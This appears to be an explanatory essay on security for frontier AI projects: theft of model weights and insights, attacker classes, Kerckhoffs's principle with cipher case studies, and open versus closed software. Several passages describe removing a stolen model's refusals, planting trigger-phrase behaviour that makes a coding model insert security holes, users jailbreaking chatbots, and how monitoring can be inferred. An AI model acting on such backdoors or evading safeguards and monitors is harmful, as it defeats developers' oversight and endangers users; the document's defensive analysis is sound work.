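# Secrecy and team size as security measures for frontier AI development

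## What a frontier AI project has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI project is an organisation, or part of one, that develops AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the best-known ones. Rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want what these projects hold. People who worry about this often propose either concealing the work or keeping the team small. Others reply that a larger and more open team catches more faults and more wrongdoing. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different assets and attackers in mind.

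### Weights and insights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

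Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's supervision. Developers monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who runs a copy on his own machines faces no monitoring and can retrain the refusals away, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that he could also distribute the stripped version to others at scale. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, which makes the theft less damaging if the worry is economic competition between countries. Nevo's own worry is misuse, and a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears.

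Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, includes in this category methods for training a model, such as the transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), for improving it after its main training, and for running it faster or more cheaply. Such progress is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year.

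A stolen insight can help a thief build better models, perhaps over several generations, if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these can still sell the insight to someone who has them. The likely buyers of insights and weights therefore differ somewhat. Weights are ready to run, so anyone who can pay for the servers can use them, while a training recipe is useful mainly to a rival developer or a state.

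The two assets also differ in how a project can guard them. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The project can keep them on a few guarded servers, forbid copies on laptops and watch for large transfers. It can also cap the speed of outgoing connections. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to send out. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, and can instead work through an interface that returns the model's answers and makes the weights hard to copy.

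None of this protects an idea that an engineer can explain over dinner. Insights exist in code, documents, chat logs, slides and people's heads, often in several at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easily a project can protect it. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is one of the field's most important ideas and is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Large engineering systems, with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal.

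Outsiders can infer part of a model's architecture from its published test results, its answers and how long it takes to respond, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A thief who has the weights can also work out some of the methods used to produce them.

### Theft and sabotage, insiders and outsiders

Theft is a loss of confidentiality, in which someone obtains a copy while the owner keeps the original. Sabotage is a loss of integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. The paper distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. The everyday word "sabotage" covers both. An attacker would be subverting a coding model, for example, by making it insert security holes whenever it meets a certain phrase.

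A thief has to read something and get it out, while a saboteur has to change something and may not need to take anything. A barrier around the project's secrets therefore does little to stop an employee inside it from tampering with training data. Both RAND studies deal with theft, so a good rating on RAND's scale doesn't ensure protection against sabotage, although some of the same controls would help.

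An outsider is an attacker who starts without authorised access, whether a lone hacker or an intelligence service. An insider has authorised access and uses it to steal, leak or sabotage, or has access that others exploit. Outsiders often work through insiders. They can bribe an employee, appeal to his convictions or extort him, sometimes by coaxing him into a breach that looks trivial and then threatening to report it. An intelligence service can also train its own people to be strong job candidates and wait for the project to hire one.

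An attacker can also use elicitation, drawing out a researcher in what seems to be ordinary shop talk at a conference. The researcher intends no harm and may never learn what he gave away. Recruitment is a realistic threat too. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a foreign royal had tried to hire an OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with bugging a conference room.

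### Five classes of attacker

To compare defences, RAND grouped attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and matched each class with a security level meant to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same classes to insights.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Level 1: likely stops amateur attempts |
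| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Level 2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Level 3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | Level 4: likely stops most standard state operations |
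| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Level 5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

Class 5 attackers have a hundred times the staff and a thousand times the budget of class 3 attackers. The states in the top two classes can also intercept communications and give their operatives legal cover. Each of the leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, while class 5 covers only their few highest priorities. The lower security levels are described as "likely" to stop the matching class of attacker, but level 5 is described only as one that "could plausibly" do so, and in 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was impossible to achieve at the time.

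Insiders are hard to place on this scale because it measures resources, and their advantage is access. A senior researcher with a grudge has less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND puts the two in the same class because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Level 2 does not cover insiders, and RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

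A planted employee is even harder to classify. He has an insider's access and a state's backing, so he belongs to class 3 by one test and to class 4 or 5 by the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss planted operatives under level 4, where they rely mainly on dividing information so that no employee can reach all of it, and they concede that such people remain difficult to detect. A project at level 3 presumably has defenses against a disgruntled engineer, but it may have no good ones against an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service spent years preparing.

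These classes and levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists for the first study, and twenty took part in the workshop for the second. They largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. The scale is therefore more useful as a common vocabulary than as a way to predict which attackers will succeed.

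The security levels that developers have reached are only partly public. Some have committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. That rating came from two unnamed people, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If those people are right, two of the leading developers lack reliable protection against an ordinary state operation, let alone a top-priority one.

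### What "secret" and "small" can mean

A project can hide its existence. It can also acknowledge that it exists but hide what its systems can do, or advertise what they can do but hide how it built them. Restricting access is a separate measure from concealment, and it can work even against an attacker who knows what the project is and what it has.

Anthropic's conduct in August 2026 illustrates the difference. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed a stronger model, which it called "Model 2", and had written that it had no current plans to release it. The public learned that the model existed and roughly how strong it was, but got no access to it. Conversely, a hidden project could guard its files badly and trust that nobody will come looking. That would not stop its own staff, who know where to look.

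"Small" can refer to a project's headcount or its access count. Headcount is the number of people the project employs. Access count is the number who can reach a given asset, and it can vary widely between assets. A company with thousands of employees might let a few dozen read its weights, while a fifteen-person start-up that keeps everything in a shared folder has an access count of fifteen for every asset.

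The security argument about team size is mostly about how many people can access the model weights. Some experts in RAND's 2024 study insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people are authorised to access them, perhaps only "the low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested easing the dispute with tighter interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it.

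The number of people with access to insights is harder to reduce, because researchers and engineers have to know how a model works to improve it. Companies can also, out of habit, give access to more people than the work requires. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anybody there who could access its code could also see the technical details of many company projects. In a company run that way, the number depends on who has access to the code, so dismissing people who never had that access would not reduce it.

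A project may also be open to outside scrutiny, meaning that auditors, regulators or the public can examine what it does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for developers to give independent evaluators access to their internal systems, Daily Sabah reports. A developer that did so would give more people access but would not have to publish anything. This kind of scrutiny weakens security somewhat, though far less than publication would.

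A project of any size can be secret or open. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and hid its purpose from the public. EleutherAI, a small volunteer research group, published the weights and training code of its language model GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022.

The question of whether secrecy or a small team makes a frontier AI project more secure is therefore several questions, each about whether a particular measure lowers a particular risk from a particular source. The project can hide its existence, its capabilities or its methods, cut its headcount, or cut the number of people with access to a particular asset. The risks are theft of weights, theft of insights, and sabotage. The threat may come from an outsider of a given class, an insider acting alone, or an insider whom an outsider has recruited, deceived or planted.

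## Secret designs and secret keys in cryptography

Cryptographers have argued for more than a century about which parts of a security system its owner needs to keep secret. A cipher combines a method of scrambling messages, which many people can use, with a key, a short secret value that sender and receiver share. Relying on attackers not knowing the method is called security through obscurity, and most cryptographers consider it a mistake. Their reasons apply much better to some parts of a frontier AI project than to others.

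### What Kerckhoffs asked for

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system should not need secrecy and should cause no harm if the enemy obtained it. This became Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The third requirement was that users should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

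Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks and machines. At the time, the French army used a codebook that had to be kept hidden, so more or less only commanders-in-chief could use encrypted messages. Kerckhoffs argued that the risk grew with the number of people who held such a system, because any battle one of them fought in could compromise it, even if nobody took a bribe. The army could protect its codebook by issuing few copies, but then most officers couldn't write in cipher. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

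In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the requirement into a working assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He thought this was pessimistic but realistic in the long run, because an owner must expect outsiders to learn how the system works eventually. His theory left out invisible ink and other ways of hiding that a message exists, so his assumption doesn't settle whether concealing a whole project can work.

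### Why a key is the better secret

The argument for the principle starts from the claim that designs leak. Every user and manufacturer has a copy, and so does anyone who captures or buys a device. Kerckhoffs mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's generals, and used it to help his countrymen retake Lérida and Mequinenza.

If a secret design leaks, its owner must replace every codebook or device that uses it, whereas a leaked key is easy to replace. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two further reasons to prefer keys. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one exposes little. And if a computer picks the key at random, the owner can calculate how much work it would take to guess. An 80-bit key, for example, has 2^80 possible values, about a million billion billion. Nobody can calculate how long a clever opponent will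 need to work out a design.

The owner must still change the key, and Gantmann and Akhawe write in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this part of Kerckhoffs's list. Kerckhoffs warned armies not to count on changing keys during a long campaign. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan sent a false alarm over the high-speed railway's radio system, and four trains switched to manual braking. The Next Web reported that the railway had not changed its keys in 19 years. A friend had also given the student some of the system's parameters, according to heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*, so the old keys may be only part of the explanation.

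The last premise is that public review finds faults. For example, Anthropic recently found a new way to recover the secret keys of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, while it was still only a proposal (Cryptography Engineering, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) warns that when a fault is hidden, attackers can know about it long before most defenders do. Cipher designs are short and attract expert reviewers, so this premise is stronger for them than for open and closed source code in general.

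### Mobile phones and police radios

GSM, the standard for second-generation mobile phones, had a cipher, A5/1, and a weaker one for export, A5/2. Its designers kept both secret. A rough description of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 the researcher Marc Briceno reverse-engineered both ciphers from an ordinary phone. Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner soon showed that, after a large one-off computation, a PC could find an A5/1 key in about a second from two minutes of the cipher's output.

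A5/2 was much weaker. In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller broke it in under a second, using a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted speech. Phones used the same key with both ciphers, so an attacker could pose as the network, tell a phone to use A5/2, recover the key and then decrypt a call that A5/1 had protected. The industry took several more years to bar A5/2 from new phones.

TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries, is a better-documented case. The European standards body ETSI published most of the standard in 1995 but showed the ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, only to manufacturers and others who signed non-disclosure agreements. *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, gave the first public analysis.

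The researchers extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio that anyone could buy. A flaw in the radio's command interface let them run their own code on it. The ciphers were in an encrypted module that only a protected part of the chip could decrypt. They repeatedly gave that part data to decrypt and measured tiny differences in how long it took. They worked out the module's key from these timings.

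TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it into a 32-bit register before using it, so an attacker has to try only 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion. Base stations send some messages several times, encrypted differently each time. The attacker can recognise the correct value because it decrypts all the copies to the same text. A gaming graphics card tried every value in 52 seconds. At that rate, searching all 80-bit keys would take about 460 million years.

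The reduction in TEA1's key length was deliberate. According to one of the cipher's developers, cited by Crypto Museum, TEA1 needed the reduction to get export approval, and anybody who read the code could see it. Other members of ETSI's expert group had also evaluated the cipher. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, admitted in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that customers had no public source for the real key length. He rejected the word "backdoor" and thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to believe, because in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and there are almost 17 million times as many 56-bit keys as 32-bit ones.

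Some outsiders knew about the weakness in TETRA's encryption long before 2023. Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023) points to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, which described the encryption in Italian TETRA equipment bound for Iran as "less than 40-bits". Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers in Bochum, Germany, had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and spotted the same weakness, but did not plan to publish it. Secrecy seems to have been most effective at hiding the weakness from customers, who had the most reason to want to know about it.

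Murgatroyd's best point was that most of the other flaws lay in the protocol, which ETSI had published. He was partly right. TETRA's encryption depends on the network's clock, which base stations broadcast without any proof of origin. An attacker can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse old encryption, whichever cipher it runs. Anyone could have noticed this flaw in the public documents, yet nobody reported it for decades, so publication evidently helps only if capable people examine what is published. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all. But two other flaws, in how radios agree on a session key and how they hide users' identities, came to light only after the researchers had the secret algorithms.

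TEA1 is also hard to replace, as one would expect from the argument for keys. Nobody can repair it without breaking compatibility with existing radios. To switch ciphers, an operator has to update or replace every device on the network, with no secure transition period. Meijer and colleagues expect that many operators will find this infeasible.

ETSI had meanwhile introduced three new ciphers and kept those secret too, on the strong recommendation of governments. After the 2023 disclosures, ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all seven ciphers, explaining that open scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before widespread use. The results so far are mixed. In *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, Alich, Askeland and colleagues found no practical break in TEA3, the version for emergency services outside Europe. Its 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit halves,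 which looks like a serious weakness, but the attack this suggests needs a starting value of at least 32 bits and TEA3 uses 29. They also note that TEA4 and the new TEA7 reduce their keys to 56 effective bits, and that many operators never change a key they should replace every few weeks.

Both Murgatroyd and the Dutch researchers had recommended adding a layer of end-to-end encryption between the two radios, though the researchers said they could not vouch for it. In 2025 Midnight Blue extracted one such product. The company disclosed six more flaws, including a version of AES, a respected public cipher, with its key deliberately cut from 128 bits to 56, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. AES itself was sound, but buyers could not see what the manufacturer had done to the key.

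These cases probably make secret ciphers look worse than they are. Researchers publish when they extract a secret cipher and find it weak, but ciphers that stay secret don't appear in the published research. Export rules also account for much of the weakness in A5/2 and TEA1, and governments could have required short keys in a published design too. Secrecy hid the short keys from the people who depended on them.

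### A good secret cipher and a bad public standard

Skipjack is the main counterexample. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, designed this cipher for the Clipper chip, a 1993 device that encrypted telephone calls. The government was to hold a copy of each chip's key. The NSA classified the design but let five outside cryptographers examine it, and they concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.

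The government declassified Skipjack in 1998. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds (repetitions of the scrambling step) that was slightly faster than trying every key. The attack did not work on the full cipher, so Skipjack fared far better under public review than TEA1, though its safety margin was unusually thin. Its eventual problem was the 80-bit key, which computers had made too short by about 2010.

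Clipper's flaw was in the system around the cipher. Each chip sent a data field that let the government identify the right key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected the field from tampering. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until the chip accepted a false one, usually in under an hour, and then use the strong encryption without giving the government access.

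Skipjack's designers followed Kerckhoffs's principle while keeping their design secret. They could do so because the NSA, unlike most organisations, employed many of the world's best cryptographers and could review its own work.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a published design, probably contained a backdoor. It generates random numbers that other programs use to make keys. The American standards agency NIST published it in 2006 with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, that came from the NSA. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the bits of the x-coordinate of the point sQ and keeps the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

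Calculating sP from sQ should be too hard for any observer. But suppose whoever picked the points chose them so that P = dQ, and remembered the number d. Because d times sQ equals sP, only that person could take one block of output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, calculate the next secret number and predict everything the generator produced afterwards.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this publicly in 2007. NIST withdrew the standard in 2014, a year after documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, renewed the suspicion. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA has d. But in 2012 an intruder replaced the Q in the firewalls of Juniper Networks, an American equipment maker, with a value that would have let whoever chose it decrypt customers' traffic.

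Public review found the fault within about a year, but failed to get the generator withdrawn, because companies kept using a standard that had official approval. NIST also never published how the NSA had chosen the points. Anyone who knew d, the secret number relating the points, could in effect unlock other people's secrets.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can still keep the design secret, as long as the system would be secure if the design leaked. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes a remark that the standard assumption at one NSA centre was that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. According to the same remark, secrecy was then one more obstacle for the enemy.

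A secret design can hold up attackers, but it is hard to predict for how long. British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine were stuck for a time because they didn't know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski correctly guessed that the wires simply ran in alphabetical order.

Keeping the design secret adds a layer of protection, but it also means fewer people can check the design. The owner can partly make up for this by bringing in outside reviewers who promise confidentiality, as the NSA did. Obscurity, which Murgatroyd defended as "a way of maintaining security", was close to the only protection TEA1 had. Anyone who knew the design could read the traffic with an afternoon's programming and a graphics card.

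### Which part of an AI project is the key?

A frontier AI project has many keys in the ordinary sense, such as passwords, the codes inside hardware tokens and the encryption keys for stored files. Staff can change them after a theft, and can limit what a single theft exposes by giving each person a different one.

Model weights need secrecy too, but replacing them after a theft doesn't restore security as replacing a key does. A developer whose weights are stolen can train another model, but the thief's copy will still run. Weights are more like the message than the key, because changing a cipher's key doesn't restore the secrecy of messages that an enemy has already read.

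If a project encrypts its stored weights, a thief who takes the disks gets nothing useful, and the project has only a short key to guard. But its processors need the decrypted numbers to run the model, so an attacker who controls a running server may be able to copy them there. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2013) observed that large, structured secrets shared by many users are compromised much faster than random secrets with a single user. Weights are large and structured, and they have to be on every server that runs the model. Their size does give the defender one advantage, since a thief can't copy them onto a scrap of paper as he could a 128-bit key.

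Algorithmic insights look more like cipher designs than keys, since many people have to know them and can't be made to forget them. But Kerckhoffs's remedy doesn't work for them. Publishing a good cipher doesn't weaken it, because its security depends on the key, but publishing a valuable training method gives it away. Rivals may also discover the method themselves, while a random 128-bit key is practically impossible to guess.

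Princeton CITP uses the example of a troopship crossing an ocean. The navy can't encrypt the ship, so it has to keep the route secret. An AI project has to protect its insights in much the same way, except that a route only needs to stay secret until the ship arrives.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies most directly to the project's defences, such as its access controls, alarms and network. These should hold against someone who knows exactly how they work, because an insider may well know. The project can then withhold the details from outsiders and let selected reviewers look for faults. Kerckhoffs's older worry about codebooks still applies to the weights and insights themselves, because each additional person who holds them gives the project another way to lose a secret it can't replace. His army could adopt a cipher that was safe to teach to everyone, but an AI project can't do that with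 its weights and methods, so it has to limit how many people can reach them or how much each person can take.

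## Whether open or closed software is harder to attack

The servers, access controls and internal tools that protect a frontier AI project's weights run on software, and attackers often get in through flaws in it. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into a compiled program that a computer can run but people find hard to follow. Developers of open software publish the source code, while developers of closed software distribute only the compiled program or keep that on their own servers too. An operating system can have millions of lines of code, so its reviewers have far more to check than reviewers of a cipher do.

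### Open design and many eyes

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting stored information. Levchenko was still teaching from the list in 2017, in *Principles*. One principle, open design, is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to computers. Saltzer and Schroeder added that open design lets sceptical users check a system for themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, though that doesn't apply to a tool that a company runs only for itself.

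Some people used to military security would keep even a sound design secret, arguing that this makes breaking in more expensive and raises the attacker's risk of getting caught. Gene Spafford of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, helped spread the slogan "no security through obscurity" in 1990. He later took part of it back, writing that the trouble comes when owners try to hide a known flaw indefinitely.

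Open-source programmers went further than Saltzer and Schroeder. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a late-1990s essay about how volunteers built the Linux operating system, Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. *Understanding Linus's Law for open source security*, which defends the idea, concedes that nobody knows how many eyeballs are enough. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed another difficulty. Ordinary users complain about crashes, but they don't try to gain access they shouldn't have, so a security hole can go unreported until somebody looks for it.

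### Why openness might make no difference

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making bugs easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. He gave a fuller derivation in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random test triggers bug i with a small probability Eᵢ. The chance that the bug remains after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt), so the chance that it remains and the next test triggers it is about Eᵢ × e^(−Eᵢt). Summing this over all the bugs gives the program's failure rate after t tests.

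After testing for time t, testers have found most of the bugs with a high failure rate Eᵢ, while those with a very low Eᵢ rarely cause failures. Most of the remaining danger comes from bugs whose Eᵢ is near 1/t. Anderson argues that in a large program, after long testing, the density of bugs with failure rate E is roughly K/E, where K is a constant that depends on the code's initial quality. The sum then becomes the integral of (K/E) × E × e^(−Et) over all values of E. This equals K/t, so ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times as reliable.

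Now hide the source code from everybody, testers and attackers alike, and suppose that this makes each bug λ times harder to find. The t tests now remove only as many bugs as t/λ tests with the source would have. An attacker who somehow had the source would find holes at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But he doesn't have it, so he works λ times more slowly:

(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

Closing the source slows testers and attackers by the same factor, λ, so the factor cancels. Suppose that after 10,000 hours of testing open-source software, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a hole. If the source is closed and λ is 5, the same testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours of open-source testing. An attacker with the source would then need about 2,000 hours, but without it the search takes five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and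 5 for mature systems.

The effects cancel only if secrecy slows the testers as well as the attacker. If the testers have the source and the attacker doesn't, the failure rate the attacker meets is K/(λt), so secrecy helps by the full factor λ. Anderson answers that a vendor's own staff do only a little of the testing. A few dozen employees may work with the source for months, but then tens of thousands of outsiders try the compiled program, and their effort soon far exceeds the staff's, even if λ is as high as 100.

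That answer doesn't apply to a tool that an AI project builds for its own use, because all of its testers are insiders who can read the source. Keeping the source closed probably does slow outsiders down. By publishing it, the project would give up the factor λ in exchange for more testing, and with λ = 5 it would gain only if outsiders multiplied the useful testing more than fivefold. Many strangers study Linux, but few would study one company's internal file server so closely. Employees can read the source in either case, so keeping it closed doesn't slow an insider.

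### What upsets the balance

Anderson's result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistical analysis, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He did not claim that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice.

Vendors and customers can both be slow to fix bugs. IBM used to fix a fault in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported it, and customers often delay installing a fix because they fear it will break something else. Openness can help attackers during these delays. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can read the Linux source code to see whether it applies, while testing it on Windows takes more work. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that disclosing flaws to everyone, rather than in a limited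 way, made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets.

Bugs are often related, too. For about twenty years, few people outside the payment industry looked at the design of the special processors banks use to protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more. Obscurity had delayed the attacks without making the processors more secure, and by 2005 Anderson judged the technology "largely ineffective".

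Testers also differ in skill and motivation, and hostile ones find more flaws. When a British broadcaster scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek*, for example, German students worked hard to break the scrambling. Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users as Linux, so by the simple formula it should have been ten to twenty times as reliable, but each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that Linux started with better code or had more effective testers.

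Defenders have the most trouble when a program has a very large number of rare bugs. If it has a million bugs that would each take a billion hours to find, an attacker, who needs only one, will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, with roughly a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, could not rule out from the available data that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for years. If so, the formula is too optimistic, and finding and fixing vulnerabilities barely reduces the number left.

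### Swire's model

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) examines why soldiers favour secrecy and programmers distrust it. He starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, and so does the second, unless he saw the first man fall or was warned by him. The pit becomes useless once its location is on the internet.

The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how well it works against a first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each, and whether they share what they learn. It also depends on whether the defender can change the defence between attacks, for example by digging new pits at random every night. Nearly all of these factors count against secrecy for mass-market software, because a hacker can buy a copy, try one attack after another at home and post whatever works.

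Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that whether to disclose depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The open-source movement is right to favor publishing when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the military is right to favor secrecy when it mainly helps attackers. The hard cases are those where disclosure helps both a lot, such as information sharing between intelligence agencies.

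A company's choice to open or close its code is weak evidence of which option is more secure for it. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, points out that the incentive to disclose also depends on competition, so an AI company may keep its code closed because of its rivals even when outside review would make the code safer.

When a company offers a chatbot to the public, some users try to get it past its refusals. Each attempt takes little effort, the reply shows whether it worked, and people post successful prompts for others to copy. Users will soon work out a secret list of forbidden phrases. But the model runs on the company's servers, so the company can change a filter for everybody overnight and close the accounts of users who probe too much. It can also keep its monitoring secret. Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because an attacker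 who never sees the camera learns nothing about it by attacking. The company has to be careful about how it acts on what it sees, since closing an account as soon as it trips a detector would show the user what the detector looks for.

Stealing weights is closer to a first attack. Swire's example is an electric power grid with several control centres. An enemy can't rehearse an attack on the grid because he will learn how the centres depend on one another only during the real attack. An outsider trying to get through an AI project's internal network is in much the same position. Decoy files, unannounced alarms and an unusual layout may all catch him, and although he needs to succeed only once, he may not get a second try.

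This advantage is smaller than it looks. An intruder who gets a foothold can watch for months before copying anything, and much of the network will consist of commercial products that he can buy and take apart. An insider already knows where many of the hidden defenses are. Shostack (2004) objected in *Swire on Disclosure* that defenders find it harder to estimate how much attackers learn than Swire allowed, and that a low estimate leads to bad decisions. Swire agreed that making this estimate was often hard. A project that expects an intruder to need weeks to map its network could easily be wrong.

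Once a model's weights are stolen, secrecy no longer protects it. Dave Aitel (2004), founder of the security company Immunity, complained that Swire had misunderstood how people attack software. Aitel argued that someone who holds a program controls it completely and can run it as many times as he needs. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on somebody else's system. That limit applies to an attacker who can reach the model only through its developer's system, but a thief who has the weights gains the control Aitel described. He can test the model's refusals without limit and restore the original whenever an experiment fails.

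### Linux, Heartbleed and xz

The best-known test of Linus's law is by Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*. They studied the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial version of Linux. They used its change logs to work out how many developers had changed each file and which developers had worked on the same code, then compared this with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than files changed by fewer. Files changed by otherwise separate groups of developers were also more likely to have one.

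Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis on the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, and added 18 months of newly found Linux vulnerabilities. Across the three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable. Meneely reports in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that only 3% to 6% of the files in each project had a vulnerability after release.

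These figures are weaker evidence against Linus's law than they first appear. Meneely and Williams counted only people who changed the code, while Raymond also included people who read and test it. The files that many people change are probably also the big, complicated and important ones, which would have more holes whoever wrote them, and which researchers have more reason to search. Never Work in Theory's *Don't Touch My Code* (2011) describes a study of Windows, which is closed, that partly addressed this problem. It reports that components with more minor contributors had more failures even after the researchers controlled for other known influences on quality. Those were failures of all kinds, though, not just security holes. The researchers recommended reviewing minor contributors' changes more closely, which is compatible with having many people read the code.

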